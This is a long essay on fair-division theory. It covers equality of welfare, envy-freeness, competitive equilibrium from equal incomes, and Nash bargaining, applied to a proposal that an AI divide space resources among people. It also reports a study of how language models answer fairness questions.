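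Some value systems take far more resources to satisfy than any taste in wine. Suppose an AI divides 1,001 star systems between two parties. The first needs 10 systems to be completely satisfied, and the second, which wants as many happy people as possible, needs 10,000. Each party's satisfaction rises in proportion to its holdings until it reaches that number. To make the parties equally satisfied, the AI must give the first one system and the second a thousand, so that each has a tenth of what it wants. With equal shares, each holds 500.5 systems. The first is fully satisfied and has 490.5 left to trade or give away, and the second has about 5% of what it wants. Equality of welfare therefore lets the most demanding party take almost everything, and gives everyone a reason to become more demanding.

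Dworkin also doubted that welfare could be defined well enough to equalize. People have hopes that go beyond their own lives, such as the discovery of life on Mars, and it would be odd to compensate them when such hopes fail. Counting only the disappointments that a person can reasonably regret doesn't help, because this measure of welfare already depends on a theory of fair shares. Nobody can reasonably regret lacking more than their fair share.

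In 1989 Arneson and the political philosopher G. A. Cohen replied that Dworkin had refuted only the crudest version of the welfare view. Arneson proposed equality of opportunity for welfare, under which people should start with equally good prospects, including prospects of changing their preferences. On this view, Louis had the same opportunity to be happy as everyone else and chose to give it up, so nobody owes him wine. But someone who acquired an expensive taste through no choice of their own may deserve help.

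Cohen's example was Paul, who loves photography, and Fred, who loves fishing, which is cheaper. Paul would happily take up fishing if he enjoyed it, but he hates it. If Paul should be compensated for a bad leg because it is bad luck, Cohen saw no good reason to deny him compensation for an expensive hobby that he couldn't help having.

Dworkin answered that people don't experience their tastes as bad luck. An unwanted craving might count as a handicap, and the imaginary insurance could cover it. But Paul values photography and wouldn't want a pill that made him indifferent to it, so he can't sensibly call his love of it a misfortune. Dworkin also argued that Arneson's compromise reduces to plain equality of welfare, because even Louis cultivated his palate since he already admired refinement, and he never chose to admire it.

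Cohen replied in 2004 that Paul regrets how much his taste costs, which is a fact about the world and not about him, and needn't regret the taste itself. For Dworkin, the cost isn't an injustice, because it reflects what other people give up when Paul gets his cameras, and an equal share has to take their wants into account. The two disagree about whether fairness concerns what people give up for one another, in which case the high price gives Paul no grounds for complaint, or how people's lives go, in which case the price is one more piece of bad luck.

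The proposal for AI values suits Dworkin's view in one respect, because it uses idealized values, which already exclude cravings that people would disown on reflection. Cohen's view would also require the AI to measure each party's satisfaction on a common scale and decide which of their values the parties could have avoided. An AI that can predict what ten billion people would want on reflection might be able to judge which values were avoidable, but preferences alone don't supply a common scale of satisfaction. Still, a defender of equal shares should admit that some people will be lucky in what they care about.

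### How trade can create envy

Everyone in Dworkin's auction buys at the same prices, but people trading privately may get different terms, even when they start with equal shares. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo each hold one near unit and one far unit of land. Ana and Ben value near land at 10 and far land at 1. Cleo values near land at 1 and far land at 10. Ana swaps her far unit for Cleo's near unit.

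| | Ana | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 1 near, 1 far: 11 | 1 near, 1 far: 11 | 1 near, 1 far: 11 |
| After Ana's swap | 2 near: 20 | 1 near, 1 far: 11 | 2 far: 20 |
| Both sell to Cleo, on different terms | 1.8 near: 18 | 1.2 near: 12 | 3 far: 30 |

The result of the swap is efficient, because Cleo wants Ben's far unit but has no near land left to give him for it, and Ana won't part with hers. But Ben now prefers Ana's share to his own, by 20 to 11, although he and Ana have the same values and started with the same land. Hervés-Beloso, Khan and Moreno-Garcia (2025), in *On No-Envy and Fair Allocations in General Equilibrium Theory*, argue that envy is justified only between people who began with the same resources, a condition that Ben's envy meets.

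Perhaps envy arises only when people overlook better deals. Ben could have acted sooner and offered Cleo his far unit for nine tenths of her near unit. That would have left Cleo with 20.1 and Ben with 19, and both would have preferred this to the result of Ana's swap.

Allan Feldman and Alan Kirman proved in 1974 that trade from equal shares can lead to envy even when the outcome is in the core, meaning that no group could do better by withdrawing with its own equal shares and trading only among its members. The last row of the table is an example. Ana gives up her far unit for 0.8 of Cleo's near unit, and Ben gives up his for only 0.2. Cleo now has 30, and could get at most 22 by trading with only one of them. Ana and Ben have 30 between them, and without Cleo they would have 22. So no breakaway group can do better, yet Ben would rather have Ana's 1.8 near units than his own 1.2. He got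 less because he was worse at bargaining. Making everyone trade at one common price would remove the envy, as the next section explains.

None of this can happen with two parties who have convex preferences and always prefer more. If Ana and Ben have traded from equal shares and Ana prefers Ben's share to hers, she must also prefer a half-and-half mixture of the two shares to her own. (Convexity guarantees only that the mixture is no worse than her share. But she would still prefer Ben's share with a sliver removed, and the mixture made with that trimmed share is no worse than hers, so the full mixture is better.) The two shares together make up everything, so the half-and-half mixture is an equal share, which is what Ana started with, and she would not have agreed to the trade. With three parties the argument fails because an equal share is the average of all three shares. In the example,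 the average of Ana's and Ben's shares after the swap is 1.5 near and 0.5 far, which nobody had offered Ben.

An efficient and envy-free division may also not exist if preferences are not convex. Suppose Ana and Ben can each settle only one region, so a share is worth the number of near systems or the number of far systems in it, whichever is larger. There are four near systems and two far ones. Equal shares are worth 2 to each person. Efficiency requires one person to take all the near systems and the other to take all the far ones, which gives them utilities of 4 and 2. The second person then envies the first. Nonconvex preferences seem quite possible in the far future, since some projects may be worth doing only in one place and on a large scale.

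In any efficient outcome, at least one person envies nobody. Otherwise you could start with any person, move to someone they envy, then to someone that person envies, and eventually return to a person you had already met. Giving each person in that loop the share they envy would make them all better off, so the outcome couldn't have been efficient. Thomson reports that if an economy contains enough copies of each kind of party, every core outcome is envy-free, because Ben's twin and Ana's twin can always undercut a lopsided deal. Ten billion people would include many with nearly the same values, but this result applies only if they can all find and switch trading partners, which a few chance swaps don't guarantee.

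### Whether people judge by envy

Herreiner and Puppe (2004), in *Envy Freeness in Experimental Fair Division Problems*, tested whether people care about this kind of envy. They gave 216 students at the University of Bonn a questionnaire about dividing five indivisible objects among three people. Two of the possible divisions were efficient and gave the three people the same payoffs of 40, 52 and 52. In one, nobody envied anybody. In the other, the first person envied the second, whose objects would have given the first person 55. Of the students who picked one of these two divisions, 60 chose the envy-free one and 27 chose the other. A concern for equality or total welfare can't explain the difference, because the payoffs were identical. Only five students gave envy-freeness as their reason, so most seem to have responded to it without being able to name it.

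Herreiner and Puppe also had 204 people bargain by computer for real money, in pairs or groups of three. Anyone whose group failed to agree in time got nothing. Pairs reached efficient agreements 85% of the time. In the games where they knew each other's exact payoffs, they chose the division with the smallest payoff gap 84% of the time. Only 51% of their agreements were envy-free. For groups of three the figures were 92%, 69% and 30%, and the 30% includes even divisions that used money only to reduce envy. Herreiner and Puppe concluded that envy-freeness is a secondary criterion, which people use when equality and efficiency don't settle the matter.

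A questionnaire published in 2007 included a problem in which envy-freeness conflicts with equal payoffs. Three people are to divide three objects and 5 units of money. The first person values the objects at 45, 30 and 25, the second at 35, 40 and 25, and the third at 50, 5 and 45. Suppose the first person gets the first object, the second the second and the third the third. If the second person also gets the money, everyone has a payoff of 45, but the third person would prefer the first person's object. If the third person gets the money instead, nobody envies anybody, but the payoffs are 45, 40 and 50. Respondents chose the equal payoffs 55.1% of the time and the envy-free division 12.7% of the time.

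Envy-freeness did poorly in these experiments, but their design favoured its rival. All payoffs were in money or points, so anyone could easily see who was better off. People have no common scale for judging whether a person with a wild galaxy is better off than a person with a crowded one, and they might rely more on envy in such cases.

In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, Hosseini and Khanna (2025) gave the 2007 problems to four language models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They asked each model for the fairest division 100 times per problem. In the problem with the 5 units of money, GPT-4o proposed the equal payoffs in 8% of its answers, Gemini did in 2%, and the other two never did. In another problem, where 32.6% of people chose the only division with perfectly equal payoffs, GPT-4o chose it once and the others never did. Across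 all the problems, Claude proposed envy-free divisions 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.8% for people, and the other models did so less often than people.

The models probably weren't applying envy-freeness as a principle. In their explanations, they gave objects one at a time to whoever valued each most, which often happens to avoid envy, and they made many logical errors. When Hosseini and Khanna instead offered a menu of four or five divisions, GPT-4o picked the one with equal payoffs more than 60% of the time in every problem, and Claude did so more than 70% of the time in all but one. Llama and Gemini almost never picked it. All four models are old, and newer ones may answer differently. But if an AI used its own sense of fairness to work out a settlement for humanity, the result might well depend on whether it was asked to propose a division or to choose one.

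## Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes

Ben ended up with less near land than Ana because each of them made a private deal with Cleo, and Ana's was better. Competitive equilibrium from equal incomes (CEEI) replaces private deals with a single list of prices that applies to everybody. It is the exact version of Dworkin's auction, though Varian had already used it in 1974 to prove that a division can be both envy-free and efficient. CEEI is also the most obvious way to make the proposal's exchange step precise.

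### The definition

Suppose $n$ parties divide several kinds of resource, each of which they can split as finely as they like. Let $\omega_j$ be the total amount of resource $j$, and let $x_{ij}$ be the amount that party $i$ gets. Every party has a budget of one token, and tokens are useless for anything except buying resources. If resource $j$ costs $p_j$ per unit, a share $x_i$ costs $p \cdot x_i = \sum_j p_j x_{ij}$. The prices $p$ and the division $x$ form a CEEI if they meet three conditions:

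1. Budgets: $p \cdot x_i \le 1$ for every party $i$.
2. Demand: no bundle that party $i$ can afford is better for it than $x_i$. That is, $u_i(y) \le u_i(x_i)$ for every $y$ with $p \cdot y \le 1$.
3. Market clearing: $\sum_i x_{ij} = \omega_j$ for every resource $j$.

Equal division followed by trade at common prices is equivalent to an auction in which each party has the same number of tokens. If each party started with an equal share of everything and sold it at the prices $p$, each would receive the same income, $p \cdot \omega / n$, and could buy the same things. Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu's theorem guarantees that market-clearing prices exist if the resources are divisible, preferences are convex and everyone prefers more to less.

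### Why nobody envies, loses or wastes

As in Dworkin's auction, nobody envies anyone else's share. Ana, for example, could have afforded Ben's share but chose her own.

Everyone also does at least as well as they would with an equal share. Together the parties spend at most $n$ tokens and buy everything, so the total price of the resources is at most $n$ tokens. A $1/n$ share of each resource therefore costs at most one token. Every party could have bought that bundle and chose something at least as good.

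For efficiency, suppose that some other division $y$ made Cleo better off and nobody worse off. Cleo's new share must cost more than one token, or she would have bought it. Everyone else's new share must cost at least one token. If it cost less, they could have bought it, spent the change on a little extra, and done better than they did. Adding up the costs gives

$$p \cdot \omega = \sum_i p \cdot y_i > n \ge \sum_i p \cdot x_i = p \cdot \omega,$$

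which is impossible, because both divisions hand out the same resources.

This argument assumes that each party cares only about its own share, so it fails for goals that many parties have in common. It also compares CEEI only with other ways of dividing resources into separate shares. If the resources are worth more when pooled, as matter is in a shared black hole, a division can pass the test and still waste a great deal of value.

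The efficiency proof needs one more fix when a party can have enough. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues (2017), in *Competitive division of a mixed manna*, require each party to buy the cheapest of the bundles it likes best. In the earlier example, a party that needs ten star systems and a party that could use ten thousand share 1,001. At a price of $1/991$ of a token, the modest party buys its ten systems and leaves most of its token unspent, and the other party buys the remaining 991. Without this requirement, the modest party could buy hundreds of systems it had no use for. Under CEEI, whatever a satisfied party doesn't want goes to the others for nothing.

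### Ana and Ben trade

Suppose there is one unit of near resources and one unit of far resources. Ana's utility from $n$ units of near and $f$ units of far is $4n + f$, and Ben's is $n + f$. If each gets half of both resources, Ana's utility is 2.5 and Ben's is 1.

In the CEEI, near and far resources must each cost one token. If near were cheaper than far, both Ana and Ben would spend everything on near and nobody would buy far. If near were more expensive, Ben would buy only far. Since the two units together cost two tokens, far would then cost less than one token, and Ben would want more of it than exists. At equal prices, Ana buys all the near resources and Ben, who values both equally, buys all the far ones. Their utilities are 4 and 1.

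Ana gets the whole gain from trade. Ben does exactly as well as he would with an equal share, although Ana could not have gained anything without him. To see why, suppose the two begin with equal shares and near trades for twice as much far. Ben would like to sell his whole half unit of near at that rate, but Ana's half unit of far buys only a quarter unit of near. Because Ben wants to sell more than Ana can buy, the price of near falls until he no longer cares whether he sells.

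Common prices also settle the case in which Ben envied Ana. There were three units each of near and far land, Ana and Ben valued near land at 10 per unit and far land at 1, and Cleo had the opposite values. If both kinds cost half a token per unit, Ana and Ben would together want four units of near land, one more than exists. The price of near land has to rise to two thirds of a token, and the price of far land has to fall to one third. Ana and Ben then buy 1.5 units of near land each, and Cleo buys all 3 units of far land. Their utilities are 15, 15 and 30, compared with 11 each from equal shares. Ana and Ben don't envy each other because their shares are identical, and they don't envy Cleo because her share is worth only 3 to them. Cleo does best because Ana and Ben both want the near land she sells and she is the only buyer of far land.

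### Few traders and many

Equal shares plus voluntary trade do not by themselves guarantee the outcome of 4 for Ana and 1 for Ben. Any efficient deal that leaves neither worse off than equal shares gives Ben all the far resources and some amount $b$ of near. Ana then has $4(1-b)$ and Ben has $1+b$. Ana accepts as long as $b$ is at most 0.375, so the possible outcomes run from $(4, 1)$ to $(2.5, 1.375)$. Every outcome in that range is efficient and envy-free, and which one they reach depends on who bargains harder.

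Competition narrows the range. Suppose there are two people like Ana and two like Ben, with twice the resources, and each Ben holds out for a quarter of a unit of near. Each Ana's share is then worth 3 to her, and each Ben's is worth 1.25 to him. The two Anas and one Ben could instead leave with their equal shares, which total 1.5 units of near and 1.5 of far. The Anas could still keep 0.75 of near each, and that Ben could have all 1.5 units of far, which is worth 1.5 to him. If he made the Anas a small side payment, all three would gain. The other Ben's share would be worth only 1 again, so he has a strong reason to offer better terms.

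With $N$ people of each type, no group can profitably break away as long as each Ben keeps at most $3/(6N+2)$ units of near.

| People of each type | Most near that each Ben can keep |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.214 |
| 10 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 0.005 |

Debreu and Herbert Scarf proved the general result in 1963. As the number of copies of every party grows, the set of outcomes that no group would leave shrinks to the competitive equilibria. This gives the AI a reason to choose CEEI over other deals that look fair, since a large enough group of people trading freely would end up close to it. As with envy in large economies, this holds only if people can freely regroup.

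I doubt that Ben would find the argument comforting.

The larger market has many people like Ben, and each loses his gain only because the others are equally willing to sell.

*Dividing goods or bads under additive utilities* (Bogomolnaia, Moulin and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme example, in which one party gains nothing from trade. There are eleven parties and ten kinds of resource. Ten of the parties are specialists who each want a different kind, and the eleventh likes all kinds equally. Each party has one token and each kind costs 1.1 tokens, so each specialist buys ten elevenths of its favourite kind, ten times as much of it as an equal share contains. The flexible party gets an eleventh of everything, which is exactly an equal share. Under any other outcome, some group would do better by leaving with its equal shares, because the ten specialists could do just as well without the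 eleventh party. The egalitarian-equivalent division would give the flexible party half of everything, which Bogomolnaia and colleagues consider too much.

Value systems for which the location of resources doesn't matter, such as one that values happy people existing anywhere, resemble the flexible party. CEEI protects them from loss but may give them little of the gains from trade, while parties with unusual tastes do best.

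### The Eisenberg–Gale theorem

Edmund Eisenberg and David Gale showed in 1959 that for linear utilities the AI can find the CEEI without searching for prices at all. Let $v_{ij}$ be the value of a unit of resource $j$ to party $i$, and take one unit of each resource. The AI chooses the division that maximizes the product of the parties' utilities, or equivalently the sum of their logarithms:

$$\max_{x \ge 0} \; \sum_i \ln u_i \quad \text{where } u_i = \sum_j v_{ij} x_{ij} \text{ and } \sum_i x_{ij} \le 1 \text{ for every } j$$

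The prices come out of the calculation. Let $p_j$ be the rate at which the maximum would rise if there were slightly more of resource $j$. At the best division, as *Finding Fair and Efficient Allocations* (2017) sets out,

$$\frac{v_{ij}}{u_i} \le p_j, \quad \text{with equality whenever } x_{ij} > 0.$$

Rearranged, this means that a token spent on resource $j$ would buy party $i$ at most $u_i$ of value, and exactly $u_i$ if it holds some of $j$. So each party holds only the resources that give it the most value per token, which is the demand condition. To find what it spends, multiply the equality by $x_{ij}$ and add up over the resources:

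$$\sum_j p_j x_{ij} = \frac{\sum_j v_{ij} x_{ij}}{u_i} = \frac{u_i}{u_i} = 1$$

Every party spends exactly its budget. According to *Matching Markets* (2021), the converse also holds, so every CEEI maximizes the product of the parties' utilities. The equilibrium prices and utilities are unique, even when several divisions produce them.

In the Ana–Ben example, giving Ana all the near and Ben all the far makes the product $4 \times 1 = 4$. If Ben also gets $b$ of near, the product falls to $4(1-b)(1+b) = 4(1-b^2)$. If Ana instead gets $f$ of far as well, it falls to $(4+f)(1-f)$.

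CEEI coincides here with Nash's bargaining solution when the threat point is zero for everyone, because that solution maximizes the same product. It does not coincide with bargaining from equal shares. The match extends beyond linear utilities to any concave utility function that doubles when the bundle doubles, but it fails for utility functions that also reflect attitudes to risk. Suppose two people divide two units of one resource. One person's utility equals the amount they hold, and the other's is the square root of the amount they hold, because they dislike gambling. CEEI gives each person one unit, while maximizing the product gives the cautious person only two thirds of a unit.

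The theorem is useful to an AI working for billions of people, because the problem has a single peak that standard methods can find efficiently. The AI also doesn't need to know everything about the parties' values. In the Ana–Ben example, Ana's value for far resources could be anything from 0 to 4 without changing the outcome, because she ends up with none. Bogomolnaia and colleagues call this independence of lost bids. For dividing goods under linear utilities, they prove that CEEI is the only rule that is efficient, treats identical parties alike, has this independence and always selects a single set of utilities.

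A party's values for things it does receive matter much more, and it could gain by misstating them. If Ben claimed that near was worth almost four times as much to him as far, CEEI would give him almost 0.375 units of near as well as all the far, and Ana would drop to about 2.5. But the advantage shrinks as the market grows. *Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (Peysakhovich and Kroer, 2019) proves that, in a model with randomly drawn values and resources that grow in step with the population, the expected gain from a false report falls at least as fast as one over the number of people. With a hundred Anas and a hundred Bens, one Ben can gain about a thousandth of a unit by lying.

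### Things that nobody can split

*Fair Allocation through Competitive Equilibrium from Generic Incomes* (Babaioff, Nisan and Talgam-Cohen, 2019) gives the simplest case in which no equilibrium exists. Two parties with one token each want a single indivisible object. No price clears the market, because both demand the object if it costs one token or less and neither can afford it if it costs more.

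Slightly unequal budgets fix this. If one party has 1.01 tokens, a price of 1.005 gives that party the object, and nobody else can afford it. In 2011 the economist Eric Budish turned this idea into a method for assigning places on business-school courses. Students get nearly equal budgets, and the market has to clear only approximately, so a few places may go unfilled or a few courses may be slightly over capacity. If a student still envies another's schedule, removing one course from that schedule would end the envy. The possible mismatch between places and demand grows with the number of different courses but not with the number of students, so the method suits large populations.

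Small differences in budgets don't always restore an exact equilibrium. *Competitive Equilibrium For almost All Incomes* (Segal-Halevi, 2019) shows that with four objects, an equilibrium exists for almost all budgets when there are two or three parties, but can fail to exist for a substantial range of budgets when there are four parties. With five objects, it can fail to exist even for two parties.

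Space resources are easy to divide because a galaxy contains many stars, but unique things are harder, such as a holy site that two religions claim. Suppose each religion values the site as highly as four galaxies, and they also have ten galaxies to divide. CEEI gives one religion the site and three galaxies and gives the other religion seven, so neither envies the other. If each valued the site more than all ten galaxies, even all ten wouldn't compensate the side without it, and any efficient division would leave that side envious. The AI could then hold a lottery for the site or divide time there between the religions, but some believers would reject both.

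### Projects with a minimum scale

When preferences aren't convex, an equilibrium may not exist even if the resources are perfectly divisible. Ana and Ben had four near systems and two far ones to divide, and each could settle only one region. No division was both efficient and envy-free. A CEEI division is always both, so none exists in their case.

Having more people and systems can solve this problem. With six such people, twelve near systems and six far ones, every system can cost a third of a token. Each person can then buy three systems of either kind and doesn't mind which. Four people buy near systems and two buy far ones, so everyone has 3, compared with 2 from an equal share.

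Having many people doesn't help if a project needs more than an equal share. Suppose there are five units of a resource per person, and everyone has a project that is worthless with fewer than six. If six units cost a token or less, everybody wants them and there aren't enough units. If they cost more, nobody can afford them. An AI could instead give each person a five-in-six chance of getting six units, which is better for everyone than five useless units for certain. It could also arrange for people with similar projects to combine them.

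Some parties may also want one connected territory. *Resource-monotonicity and Population-monotonicity in Connected Cake-cutting* (2017) describes a strip of land that three people cannot divide into connected pieces without either envy or waste, so no CEEI exists. A CEEI would exist if they accepted scattered plots.

### Burdens

Parties may also have to share things nobody wants, such as guard duty or the disposal of dangerous waste. CEEI extends to these burdens by turning prices into wages. Each party must earn one token and picks the least unpleasant way to do it.

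The trouble is that there can be several equilibria. In an example from Bogomolnaia and colleagues' 2017 paper, two people share three chores, a, b and c. Doing them costs the first person 1, 3 and 1 units of utility, and the second person 2, 1 and 1. Calling them Ana and Ben, the four equilibria are:

| Ana does | Ben does | Ana's burden | Ben's burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | b and c | 1 | 2 |
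| a and half of c | b and half of c | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| a and c | b | 2 | 1 |
| a, c and a sixth of b | five sixths of b | 2.5 | 0.83 |

Doing half of every chore would give Ana a disutility of 2.5 and Ben a disutility of 2. Ben is therefore no better off in the top row than under an equal split, and Ana is no better off in the bottom row. With ten parties and eleven chores, there can be as many as 1,023 equilibria with different utilities.

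An AI could choose among them with a further rule, such as taking the efficient division with the largest product of burdens, which here means 1.5 each. But with at least four parties and two chores, any rule that picks a single efficient and envy-free outcome must sometimes change its choice abruptly when the parties' values change slightly. A tiny error in estimating what people want could move someone from a light burden to a heavy one.

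The difficulty disappears if the package also contains enough good things. Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that when utilities scale with the size of the bundle and some division leaves everyone better off than receiving nothing, the equilibrium utilities are unique and again maximize the product. If item c were a benefit worth 3 to each person, Ana would do a, Ben would do b, they would split c, and each would have a net gain of 0.5. So an AI dividing the resources of space should probably assign the burdens together with the resources.

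### When growth hurts someone

Under CEEI with linear utilities, adding resources never makes anyone worse off, and *Monotonicity and Competitive Equilibrium in Cake-cutting* (2015) proves the same for land whose value varies from place to place. With other preferences, extra resources can make someone worse off.

Suppose there are ten near systems and one far one. Ana wants only near systems, and Ben needs pairs of one near and one far. Far systems are so scarce that Ben spends eight ninths of his token on the only one. He buys one near system with the rest, and Ana gets the other nine. If there were four far systems, they would be cheaper, and Ben would have more to spend on near ones. He would get four pairs, and Ana would get only six near systems. Ana would therefore lose a third of her systems if three more far systems were discovered, so she would have good reason to obstruct the search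 for them.

Letting everyone keep what they have and dividing only new discoveries can leave someone worse off than dividing everything equally. After the first round, Ana has nine near systems and Ben has one pair, made up of a near system and a far one. Three new far systems are then discovered, and each person gets 1.5 of them. Ana won't sell any near systems for far ones, so Ben still has only one pair. An equal share of everything would have given him five near systems and two far ones, enough for two pairs. He would have kept more near systems if he had known about the new far ones in advance. *AI 2040* suggests handing out the future in instalments, which carries the same risk.

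Hervé Moulin and William Thomson proved in *Can everyone benefit from growth?* (1988) that no way of dividing resources is always efficient, always lets everyone share in growth and always gives everyone at least the value of an equal share. The result still holds if the last requirement is replaced by one that sounds weaker, that nobody gets more of every resource than somebody else. CEEI is efficient and guarantees everyone at least the value of an equal share, so it can't guarantee that everyone shares in growth.

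Adding a party can also have odd effects. Thomson notes that under the equal-division market rule, a newcomer doesn't always leave all the existing parties worse off. If Cleo, who wants only far systems, joins Ana and Ben when there are ten near systems and four far ones, she bids up the price of far systems. Ben's holding falls from four pairs to about 1.8, while Ana's rises from six near systems to about 8.2. Ana therefore has an interest in who counts as a party, even though she and Cleo want different things.

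## Equal shares compared with bargaining from a threat point

When Ana and Ben divided one unit each of near and far resources, trading from equal incomes gave the same result as Nash's bargaining solution. The Eisenberg–Gale theorem guarantees this for linear utilities, but only if both parties get nothing when they fail to agree. If either would have something without a deal, the two methods can give different divisions.

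### Ana and Ben bargain

Ana's utility is still $4n + f$ and Ben's is $n + f$, where $n$ and $f$ are their units of near and far resources. The deals that matter here give Ben all the far resources and an amount $b$ of near, which leaves Ana with $4(1-b)$ and Ben with $1+b$. Let $d_A$ and $d_B$ be the utilities they would have without a deal. Nash's rule picks the $b$ that maximizes the product of their gains:

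$$\max_b \; \big(4(1-b) - d_A\big)\big(1 + b - d_B\big) \quad\Rightarrow\quad b = \frac{d_B}{2} - \frac{d_A}{8}$$

If the formula gives a negative number, Ana gets all the near resources and perhaps some of the far ones as well.

With nothing to fall back on, $b$ is 0 and the utilities are (4, 1), as in the market. If Ana and Ben instead fall back on equal division, which is worth 2.5 to her and 1 to him, $b$ is 0.1875. Ana then gets 0.8125 of the near resources, and the utilities are (3.25, 1.1875). The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives the same answer. Ana could gain at most 1.5 over equal division and Ben at most 0.375, and because the possible deals lie on a straight line, both rules give each of them half of their maximum gain. The two rules disagree when the threat point is zero for both. Owning everything would give Ana a utility of 5 or Ben a utility of 2, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule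 gives each about 62% of that, or 3.08 and 1.23.

Ben also does better if his fallback alone improves. If he would have 0.5 without a deal and Ana would have nothing, Nash's rule gives (3, 1.25).

An instruction to start from equal division is therefore ambiguous, because equal division can be either what the parties bring to a market or what they get if a negotiation fails. In the market, Ben ends with 1, which is what his equal share was worth. With equal division as the threat point, Nash's rule always gives him more than 1, because a gain of zero for Ben would make the product of the parties' gains zero.

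Ben will probably prefer the negotiation, and he can fairly argue that Ana gains nothing without him. But the competition that narrowed the range of private deals also undoes this result. With three people of each type and three times the resources, Nash's rule still gives each Ben 0.1875 of near, but if each Ben keeps more than 0.15, some group can do better by leaving with its equal shares. Nash's rule ignores such groups because it allows only full agreement or a return to the threat point. Ben would keep his extra 0.1875 only if the AI stopped people from regrouping.

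### Attitudes to risk

The two methods also need different information. CEEI uses only each party's ranking of bundles. Suppose we replace Ana's utility with its square root, $\sqrt{4n+f}$. She ranks every bundle as before, so she buys the same things at any prices and still ends up with all the near resources. Nash's rule from zero now maximizes $\sqrt{4(1-b)}\,(1+b)$, which gives $b = 1/3$. Ana's share of the near resources falls from all of them to two thirds, although her ranking hasn't changed.

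Taking the square root of Ana's utility makes her more cautious about gambles. With her original utility, she was indifferent between half of the near resources for certain and a coin flip between all of them and nothing. Now she would accept a quarter for certain instead of the coin flip. Under Nash's rule, this caution weakens her bargaining position, because someone who fears ending up with nothing will give up more to secure a deal.

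How much it costs her depends on the threat point:

| Method | Ana's share of near, original utility | Ana's share of near, cautious utility |
|---|---|---|
| CEEI | 1 | 1 |
| Nash from nothing | 1 | 0.67 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky from nothing | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky from equal division | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Nash from a coin flip for everything | 0.81 | 0.63 |

Ana's caution makes almost no difference when she can fall back on an equal share, because she then has little to fear. The coin flip in the last row decides which of them gets everything. It is the two-person version of the lottery that Yudkowsky gave up as a baseline. When both utilities are linear, the coin flip is worth as much as equal division, so the first column has the same number for both. When Ana is cautious, the flip is worth only as much to her as a quarter of everything.

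It is hard to see why a cautious party should get less of a galaxy when the AI computes the deal and no talks can break down. A defender of Nash's rule could answer that choices between gambles are the best available measure of how strongly a party prefers one outcome to another, and that a division should respond to strength of preference. CEEI takes some of this into account, since it responds to how much far land Ana would give up for a unit of near land, but it ignores how much she would risk. Nash's rule also gives a party a reason to pretend to be bolder than it is, which matters if the AI has to rely on what people report.

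Neither equal division nor Nash's bargaining rule compares one person's welfare with another's, as Mariotti notes of Nash's rule in *Fair Bargains*. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) go further in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* and define the Nash solution without assuming a natural zero or unit for utility. But Nash's rule requires each party's preferences over gambles, and people who struggle to rank two ordinary options may have no settled preference between one galaxy for certain and a 40% chance of three.

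### Nash bargaining as a market

With linear utilities, the Nash solution from a threat point of zero matches CEEI. Even without linear utilities, the Nash solution is the equilibrium of a market, though an odd one. *A Walrasian approach to bargaining games* (Trockel, 1996) turns a bargaining problem into an economy in which the goods for sale are the parties' utilities. The parties jointly own a technology that can produce any feasible combination of utilities. If they own equal shares of it, the economy's only competitive equilibrium is the Nash solution. If they own unequal shares, the equilibrium is a Nash solution that weights each party by its share.

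Suppose a unit of Ana's utility costs a quarter of a token and a unit of Ben's costs one token. The outcome (4, 1) then costs two tokens, and no feasible outcome costs more. Ana and Ben each get one of the two tokens, which buys Ana four units of her own utility and Ben one unit of his. The outcome (3.25, 1.1875) also costs two tokens, but Ben couldn't afford his part with one token, and Ana would have money left over.

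In *In What Sense Is the Nash Solution Fair?* (2005), Trockel concluded that Nash's rule is fair in the sense that perfect competition protects each side from exploitation by the other. He also answered the complaint in *Gains from trade* that a product of utilities has no independent meaning. For two parties with a threat point of zero, the product is the area of the rectangle between zero and the chosen point in utility space. This rectangle contains the outcomes that are no better for either party than the chosen one, and Nash's rule picks the point that makes its area largest. Trockel compared this with the Borda count, a voting method that scores each option by how many others each voter ranks below it.

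Equal ownership in this economy differs from equal ownership in the proposal for AI. With half of the technology and no trade, the cautious Ana could produce half of her greatest possible utility, $\sqrt{5}/2 \approx 1.12$. With half of the actual resources she would have $\sqrt{2.5} \approx 1.58$. Half of the technology gives her the same utility as a quarter of the resources. Trockel's result therefore supports Nash's rule only for someone who already accepts that people should own equal shares in producing utility, and it is hard to think of a reason for that which isn't also a reason for equal shares of the land itself.

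### Power and the no-deal outcome

The proposal stipulates equal shares regardless of what the parties could do without a deal, whereas a threat point usually depends on that. Suppose Ana is stronger and could seize three quarters of each resource, which would give her a utility of 3.75 and Ben 0.5. Nash's rule from that threat point gives Ana all the near resources and an eighth of the far ones, for utilities of 4.125 and 0.875. Ben gets less than an equal share would be worth to him.

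In bargaining from a threat point, a person can also gain by threatening harm. With equal division as the threat point, Ben gets 0.1875 of the near resources. If he could credibly threaten to spoil Ana's land unless she made a deal, lowering her fallback from 2.5 to 1.5, the formula would give him 0.3125. Ana's utility would fall from 3.25 to 2.75, and Ben would not have to carry out the threat. In a market from equal shares, the threat would gain him nothing, because the AI does not consider what would happen without a deal.

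The rule in *Gains from trade* deliberately reflects power by giving more weight to a party that would gain less from controlling the other. Another of Wei Dai's objections to it was that a small difference in power can determine the whole outcome. Suppose Alice and Carol both value a single resource linearly, and Alice owns slightly more of it. Alice would gain slightly less from controlling Carol than Carol would from controlling her, so Alice's utility gets the larger weight and she receives all of it. Another commenter pointed out that Alice would then refuse a gift that made both of them richer but left Carol ahead, because Carol would receive everything instead. The post's reply was that a party who might meet many different partners should accept the risk of losing, because it would expect to gain more from other deals than it loses from this one. That argument seems weak for a settlement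 that happens only once.

A party that could seize three quarters of the world has no selfish reason to accept half. Equal division therefore requires someone able to impose it, or parties who accept it on moral grounds or before they know how strong they will be. The main reason to take bargaining from a threat point seriously is that it requires less goodwill. It may describe what people would agree to, but Rawls objected that it lacked a starting point acceptable "from a moral point of view".

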